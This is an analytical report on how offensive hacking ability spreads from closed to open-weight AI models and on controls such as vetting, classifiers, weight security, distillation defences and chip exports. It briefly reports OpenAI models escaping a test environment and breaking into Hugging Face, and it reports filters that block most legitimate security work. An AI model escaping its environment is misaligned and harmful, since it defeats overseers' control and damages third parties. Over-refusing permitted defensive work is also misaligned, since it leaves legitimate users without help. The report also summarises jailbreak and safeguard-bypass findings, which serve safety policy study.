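Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same. Moonshot did not publish the weights until November, so anyone who wanted to run the model privately had to wait slightly longer.

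The match was with the best closed models of June, and better ones had since appeared. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, beat the hardest range in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

That ability will probably spread too. Epoch AI had scored GPT-6 Astra by October, and a lag of four to seven months from then would bring a comparable open-weight model between February and May 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Both forecasts depend on some developer catching up and then choosing to publish its model's weights.

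Although the lag hardly changed in the second half of 2026, open-weight models became much more dangerous. In June, the best of them typically stalled about a third of the way through an attack on a network with no defensive tools. In November, anyone could download a model that sometimes took over a network with antivirus software on every machine.

### What the tests leave out

The most important omission is people defending the network. In all three new ranges, nobody watches for intruders or responds to an attack, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. In a well-run company, someone who notices an intruder at the fifth step can disconnect the machine and reset the passwords.

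An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model can complete all 23 steps every time if nobody interferes, but each step has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack. The chance of finishing is

0.95^23 ≈ 31%

If each step has a 10% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of finishing drops to 9%. But many organisations have no defenders to respond to an alarm, or none at night, and an AI system may finish before anyone reacts.

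The ranges are artificial in other ways. AISI deliberately built attack paths into the two Doing Life networks, and none of the three networks uses cloud services, which many real companies rely on. AISI also did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

In a separate experiment on real software, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled test with no real victims, but it shows that an open-weight model can attack a widely used program for a modest sum.

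Results on the ranges also rest on very few attempts. A model that completes 3 of 10 attacks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). For 2 of 10, the interval is about 3% to 56%. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so the Doing Life result doesn't establish that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5, and either model could in fact be better. Failures are just as hard to interpret, because a model with a 10% chance of beating Zero Energy on each attempt would still fail 12 times in a row 28% of the time.

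Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many companies and does not need to succeed at any particular one, although failed attempts against real networks may alert defenders. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42. If the failed attempts on Doing Life cost the same, the average cost per success was about $140.

Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best out of each model, can also affect the results. In its July study, AISI made no special attempt to improve the open-weight models' performance, and it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A larger budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, can help too. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million. Attackers can also improve the software around a model, as the Prague company did when it reproduced some of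 Mythos's hacking abilities. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be no lag.

AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards to measure its full ability, but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. An ordinary criminal cannot switch off Mythos 5's safeguards, and so may find Kimi K3.1 Pro more useful even if the two models are equally capable.

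None of these studies measures how quickly the ability to help with biological weapons spreads among AI models. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities, and Epoch AI's general index combines many kinds of test. The lag for biological weapons could be shorter or longer than the lags these studies report.

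## Controlling who may use a hosted model

The developer of a closed model usually has several layers of control over its use, and each relies on different information about the user.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write a working exploit for a flaw that a software maker has just announced and fixed. The request might come from a hospital's security engineer who wants to check that the patch works, or from a criminal who wants to break into hospitals that haven't installed it.

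The developer can start by checking identity. An ordinary account needs little proof, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires more from people who want fewer restrictions on security work. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. These checks deter people who need to stay anonymous, but they cannot reveal what an approved user will do later, or that a thief has taken over an approved account. To make theft harder, Anthropic requires approved organisations to use multi-factor authentication and to replace the digital keys to their accounts at least every seven days.

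Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a model refuses depends on the text of the conversation, which rarely proves that users own the servers they ask about.

Developers add classifiers, separate AI systems that detect misuse and can stop the main model from answering. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. If the model's training and the classifiers each independently missed 10% of harmful requests, 1% would get past both. The real share is probably higher, because the same innocent-looking request may get past both.

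Account monitoring covers a longer period and can connect requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose. But some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that such customers may face limits on the company's more permissive models. It also says that OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose when a request arrives through another company's platform.

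Finally, the developer can suspend the account. That ends the user's access to this model, but the developer cannot take back code it has already supplied, and the user may switch to another model.

### Attacks that developers caught

Monitoring often catches attackers only after they have done some damage. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic banned the accounts after discovering the operation.

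Anthropic also reported the largely automated intrusions of 2025. It detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By then the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, closed accounts as it found them and notified victims.

In both cases, the suspensions stopped the attackers from using Claude but did not undo the thefts. The warnings may have been just as valuable, since a victim who knows about an intrusion can shut the intruder out. These cases cannot show how often monitoring works, because developers can report only the attacks they notice.

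### Wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked requests

Attackers and testers have bypassed the safeguards on hosted models, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent this completely. The company aims to make bypasses slow and costly enough that it can detect them before many people use them.

Early in 2025, Anthropic published a test of classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

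An outside partner tested Fable 5 with single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, writing exploits or evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the testers used 30 publicly known bypass techniques. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. However, Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some security experts doubted whether the safeguards were sufficient.

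Good figures for wrongly blocked requests are harder to find. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this figure combines correct and mistaken interventions. It also covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about hacking. Security professionals have a very different experience. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

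In an internal OpenAI test, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted users, completed 95%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*.

### Why filters hamper defenders

Hacking skills have both harmful and legitimate uses. Defenders write exploits to find out which flaws are serious, and they break into their own networks to see how far an intruder could get. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, says Anthropic separates activities with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, from risky work that also has a clear defensive purpose. Vetting can unlock only the second group.

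The problem is worse when attackers are rare among the people asking. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests for exploits, 1,000 of them from attackers. The developer can choose between a strict filter and a loose one:

| Invented example | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 950 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Defenders' requests blocked | 19,800 of 99,000 | 1,980 of 99,000 |
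| Attackers' requests answered | 50 | 400 |

With the strict filter, about 95% of the blocked requests come from defenders. The loose filter lets most of those defenders' requests through, but it also answers eight times as many requests from attackers. Vetting can improve this trade-off. If verified accounts were exempt from the filter and sent 80% of the defenders' requests, the strict filter would block only 3,960 legitimate requests. It would still stop 950 malicious ones, provided that no attacker passed the vetting.

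Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models (Mythos Preview and others of similar ability) outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic made Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. This hinders medical researchers, and Anthropic planned a separate vetted programme for some of them.

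### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The company wanted defenders to use the model before attackers had anything similar. The programmer Simon Willison independently supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

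The first users were about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* (2026) lists the launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They used the model for defensive work, mainly searching their own code for flaws, and within weeks had found thousands of serious ones.

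The first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. These sectors were better represented among the about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries, that Anthropic added in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

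This standard favours the suppliers of widely used software. A regional hospital would not meet it, but could benefit when its suppliers fixed their products. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members made up at most about 0.1% of them.

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. One week later it released Fable 5 and called the new safeguards "robust enough". Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners with the hacking safeguards lifted. Later that month, a US government order interrupted access to both models.

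In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its product for checking code, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program in October. The merged programme has three tiers, each of which includes a Mythos model.

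| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps with the review |

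The programme now admits many people whom Glasswing left out, and some get in quickly. A researcher writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described how Claude blocked their work one morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon. But individuals cannot apply for the Red Team tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that works for clients needs a further approval. The filters may still block permitted work by approved users. Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain forbidden in every tier.

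### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could verify themselves online, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's approach differed from Anthropic's partly in degree, because OpenAI also at first limited its most permissive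 model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) showed how the same request could get different answers depending on the user's access. A user asked for a working exploit for a flaw that was already public. The default GPT-5.5 either flagged the request or refused it and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit. When the user then asked for a test on a live server, GPT-5.5 declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote code for attacking live servers and tried it on a vulnerable test service. The request didn't prove that the user had permission to attack that server, so OpenAI was relying on its checks of the user, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse.

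The models offered to vetted users have since become more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). Defenders outside the programme therefore have weaker tools and face more refusals.

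The programme, now part of a wider cybersecurity effort called Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red allows simulated attacks. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small group of Red customers, and the other Red customers were due to get it within weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). A similar Google scheme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual safeguards against hacking.

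A model can exceed its limits even when its user has been vetted. During the summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI code. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the systems the user specifies, and added identity checks and closer monitoring.

Monitoring also has drawbacks for customers. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to build competing products. The company then told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of model training, and that it would use the collected data only to prevent abuse.

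These schemes also give AI companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Both also sell security products, so a security firm may depend on a competitor for access. Published criteria make favouritism harder, but Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

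### Which attackers the controls stop

Access controls work best against unskilled people who need the most capable models. A novice depends on the model for the hardest steps, which a filter is most likely to block, and has no professional record to show a vetting team. An expert can do some of those steps without help and may need the model only for ordinary programming.

Suppose 900 novices and 100 experts want to use a model for attacks, and each expert would do 20 times as much harm as a novice. If access controls stop 90% of the novices and 20% of the experts, they stop 83% of the attackers but prevent only about 42% of the harm. The controls would prevent a larger share of the harm if novices could cause a catastrophe, as they might with a pathogen if AI supplied the expertise they lack.

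If an equally capable open-weight model appears and nine in ten of the attackers who had been stopped switch to it, the controls prevent only about 4% of the harm. They may still hinder people who cannot run the open model themselves or do not know that it exists. But the filters on the closed model hamper its legitimate users as much as before.

This has begun to happen with hacking. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. About five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. If a filter withholds only what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do, it now gives little protection against someone able to run that model. Controls on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber still withhold abilities that open-weight models have not matched.

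A developer can respond by relaxing filters on older abilities while keeping them on the newest. But once attackers move to a downloaded model, the developer does not get the kind of account records that exposed the campaigns of 2025.

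## Keeping model weights, chips and model outputs from rivals

Access controls restrict only people who have to use the developer's servers. Containment is meant to stop anyone outside a protected group of organisations or countries from getting a comparable model, by keeping weights, advanced chips and training know-how inside the group. A rival can defeat containment by stealing the weights, training its own model on the closed model's answers, learning the developer's methods, or acquiring enough chips to build a model itself.

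### Theft of the weights

In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw and obtained a digital key to the company's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a long company document. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the breach. If they had copied the weights instead, Anthropic could not have shut them out, because anyone who has a model's weights can run it outside the company's access controls, as with an open-weight model.

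Theft also saves most of the cost of building a model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model, by contrast, costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides the weights, a thief would need the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

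The size of a frontier model's weights, which can fill terabytes, helps the defender by slowing theft. At a billion bits per second, a thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, in about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 million bits per second, the copy takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company that patches all its software can still lose the weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server.

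RAND defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
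| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

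The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about defence against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to specify what a data centre would need to reach that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that engineers could build now, with proven technology, to run models. The facility's limited connections and fixed software would suit an intelligence agency better than a company with millions of customers.

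In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it protected the weights of its more capable models against most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. This goal is somewhat narrower than SL3, which covers insiders. According to rud.is, the company said in August that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws. A frontier model's weights may therefore be fairly safe from a ransomware gang, but they cannot be assumed safe from a state that makes stealing them a priority.

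Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 once models can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The exact level of security needed would depend on which capable attackers remained outside an enforceable safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not need to protect their weights from each other, so an international agreement could lower the cost of containment as well as extend it more widely.

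Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that security against a superpower is implausible and that pursuing it would backfire. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would drive talent abroad. They would settle for security against well-resourced terrorists and against employees who want to publish the weights on principle. They argue that publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival state stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a state to use it for a biological attack. This argument is weaker for models that help with hacking, since hostile states already break into foreign networks and could use a stolen model to do so immediately.

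### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce those answers, token by token. The student learns from worked solutions that the teacher may have needed long and costly training to produce. Companies use the method legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor that can open accounts with the teacher's provider can also use it, without breaking into any systems.

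In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Its post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so a simple per-account cap would probably have missed much of the traffic. Anthropic also warned that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and that if the distilled model's developer publishes the weights, the dangerous abilities can spread beyond any government's control.

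Anthropic treats a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes another model noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. One defence is to show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. On Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases many of the passages that Fable writes between actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. According to rud.is, Anthropic conceded that the defences were "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

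These tests suggest that distillation can transfer some hacking ability, so distillation probably helps keep the capability lag short. It is unlikely to fully explain the short lag, because the student must already be a capable model, which takes computing power and skill to build, and it can copy only the answers that the teacher gives.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was especially weak at writing exploits, perhaps because Claude had refused to supply examples. If so, the filters that frustrate security professionals also slow down distillers. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities Anthropic gave only to vetted users, so Moonshot could not easily have collected its answers on hacking in bulk. Moonshot may have learned general programming skill from Claude and developed the rest itself.

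Tighter control of outputs can also make stealing the weights more attractive. Anthropic expects this to happen as customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to obtain the same abilities through its service.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but people carry know-how in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, and lists 44 ways for outsiders to obtain them. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to give away such an insight.

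Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that each researcher learns only what the job requires. At the lower levels of protection, this mostly extends ordinary company security. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years and need government help. They would also slow research, because it is hard for colleagues to build on each other's work without discussing it.

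None of this protects a method that a company has already published. Staff who change employers also take what they learned with them, and a researcher who visits family in a rival country may face pressure from officials there. But a government that keeps foreigners out would lose much of the expertise it wants to protect. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, cite a MacroPolo count in which over two-thirds of America's leading AI researchers had trained in other countries.

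Secrecy about methods mainly hinders companies and states that can train large models. A criminal gang that downloads a finished model can use it without knowing how it was made.

### What chip controls can limit

Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping listed products to certain countries or customers, and the government can refuse. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and also limits the sale of machines for making them.

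The theory behind chip restrictions depends on a strong link between computing power and capability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. If a country has fewer chips, its companies will probably have to train fewer or smaller models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the policy a failure. They write that after three years of tightening controls, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and the leading Chinese models were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that the controls may have sped up this change by forcing Chinese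 companies to build cheaper systems, which the companies then gave away.

The gap is narrowing, and AISI's hacking tests also found a shorter lag in 2026 than in most of 2025. But the narrowing does not show what would have happened without the controls. Chinese developers would have had more chips, along with the same published research and the same opportunities for distillation. The OpenRouter figures are even weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because customers on one platform may choose a model for its price.

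Defenders of the controls answer that the restrictions limit how many frontier models China can train and how many users its companies can serve. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 150 times as much computing to train Grok 4 in 2025 as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Better methods and different choices account for some of that difference, so it is not a measure of the controls' effect.

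An invented example shows how both sides could be partly right. One country has 400,000 advanced chips and another has 100,000. Each uses half for training and half for serving customers. Training a frontier model takes 300,000 chip-months, the equivalent of 100,000 chips running for three months.

| Model | Country with 400,000 chips | Country with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Today's frontier model | 8 a year | 2 a year |
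| Next generation, needing four times the computing | 2 a year | 1 every two years |
| Today's capability after its training cost falls by 90% | 80 a year | 20 a year |

The country with fewer chips falls behind in the next generation of models but can soon build many models as capable as today's. If it publishes even one of them, attackers everywhere can use it.

A government that wants thousands of AI agents to attack foreign networks at once needs chips to run them all, so a chip shortage would limit the scale of the attack. But a shortage inside China does not limit a criminal elsewhere who downloads a Chinese model and rents American chips. Chip controls are therefore more useful for limiting what a rival state can do at scale than for keeping small groups from using abilities that models already have.

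The export controls also change over time. By July 2026, the US government had approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, though the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying it. Larger sales of such chips would make the controls less effective at limiting both the training and serving of AI models.

### A nonproliferation plan aimed at terrorists

The nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* uses many of the same tools, but against terrorists and other rogue actors instead of rival states. Its three parts are compute security, information security and AI security.

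Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, and trusted buyers could skip the application if they reported each resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, helped by tamper-evident cameras, and check that owners had scrapped the chips they declared obsolete.

Chips' built-in software could be changed so that a chip estimates its location from the time signals take to reach it from several known points. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is often enough to identify the country. The chip could then disable itself if it was in the wrong place, or if its authorisation was not regularly renewed. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these features to be perfect, only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. They hope China would guard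 its own chips for the same reason that the United States wants Russia to guard its uranium.

Information security covers model weights and research secrets. Besides measures like those in RAND's lower security levels, the plan asks governments to share intelligence about hackers with AI companies and help them vet staff.

AI security restricts the use of hosted models through refusals, filters and identity checks. Governments would test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is secret. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a licensing system because good practice changes too quickly. They would instead presume developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause great harm.

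Toner accepts that each part may be useful but rejects indefinite denial as the goal. She argues that chip controls suit the goal of limiting access to frontier capabilities, but not that of denying terrorists the fixed level of capability they need, because a handful of chips can eventually supply it. She doubts that location checks and similar features would protect against terrorists, but thinks they might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement about advanced AI.

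Toner's criticism is strongest against compute security. Guarding weights and filtering hosted models can still delay a terrorist's access, even if the terrorist owns a few chips. The two sides are closer than her essay suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to improve resilience. Toner supports short delays for the same reason. They differ mainly over how much control to impose to gain that time.

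### Publishing weights is irreversible

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, all these forms of containment end for that model, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. RAND notes that guarding specific copies then no longer has any value.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in both hacking and biology, which suggests the lag may be short for biological knowledge too. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

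Closed models have weak safeguards too. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their hosted models for all users at once. When someone finds a new danger in an open-weight model, its developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch, which attackers have no reason to do.

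Publishing model weights also helps defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models can stop many more attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

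A developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. It can remove the model's refusals and retrain it for harmful tasks, as attackers may do, and then test what it can do. It can also leave material about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, so that attackers have less knowledge to extract. This approach is harder to apply to hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming. Separate filters can protect an honest company that runs an open-weight model, but an attacker will leave them out.

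If the tests reveal a serious danger, the developer can publish a weaker model or keep the weights closed. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, which would take that choice away from individual companies and countries.

For less extreme risks, the developer can offer the model through its own servers before publishing the weights, watch for misuse and give defenders time to respond. Moonshot could still have restricted or withdrawn Kimi K3.1 Pro in the weeks before it published the weights.

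## Export controls on software, from encryption to Claude Mythos 5

The United States has also used export controls to restrict software. It restricted encryption this way until 2000, and two Claude models in June 2026. In both cases the government wanted to keep a capability from foreigners, but the controls also affected Americans.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, most of its users were governments and armies, and the United States classed encryption products as munitions. For each sale abroad, a company needed a licence that named the product and the customer, and approval could take months. These controls mainly benefited the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

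In 1992 the government agreed to faster approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, and a personal computer of the time could find the right one in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to find a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own encryption standard.

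The limit also weakened security at home. Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export controls. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed for export. While a federal grand jury investigated, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, and the investigation ended without charges. Foreign programmers could also add encryption to open-source software exported from the United States without it.

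By the late 1990s, online commerce needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were ready to sell it. The armed forces also wanted ordinary commercial products that were secure enough for their own use. Five House committees had approved a bill to loosen the export controls by the time Vice President Al Gore announced in September 1999 that the government would relax them. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single review.

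Diffie and Landau nevertheless judge that the controls prevented widespread use of encryption for forty of their fifty years. The NSA could tolerate some leaks because, as long as few people encrypted their messages, it could read most of the world's traffic, and an encrypted message stood out as worth recording. Restricting a dangerous AI model is harder, because a single capable attacker with access may be enough to cause serious harm.

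AI differs from encryption in other ways. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its spread made computer systems safer, whereas a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. PGP was also small enough to print and easy to copy, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Reddie stresses this difference in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The government could have a closed model switched off in an evening, which was never possible with PGP. PGP's closest counterpart today is an open-weight model.

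### The order of June 12

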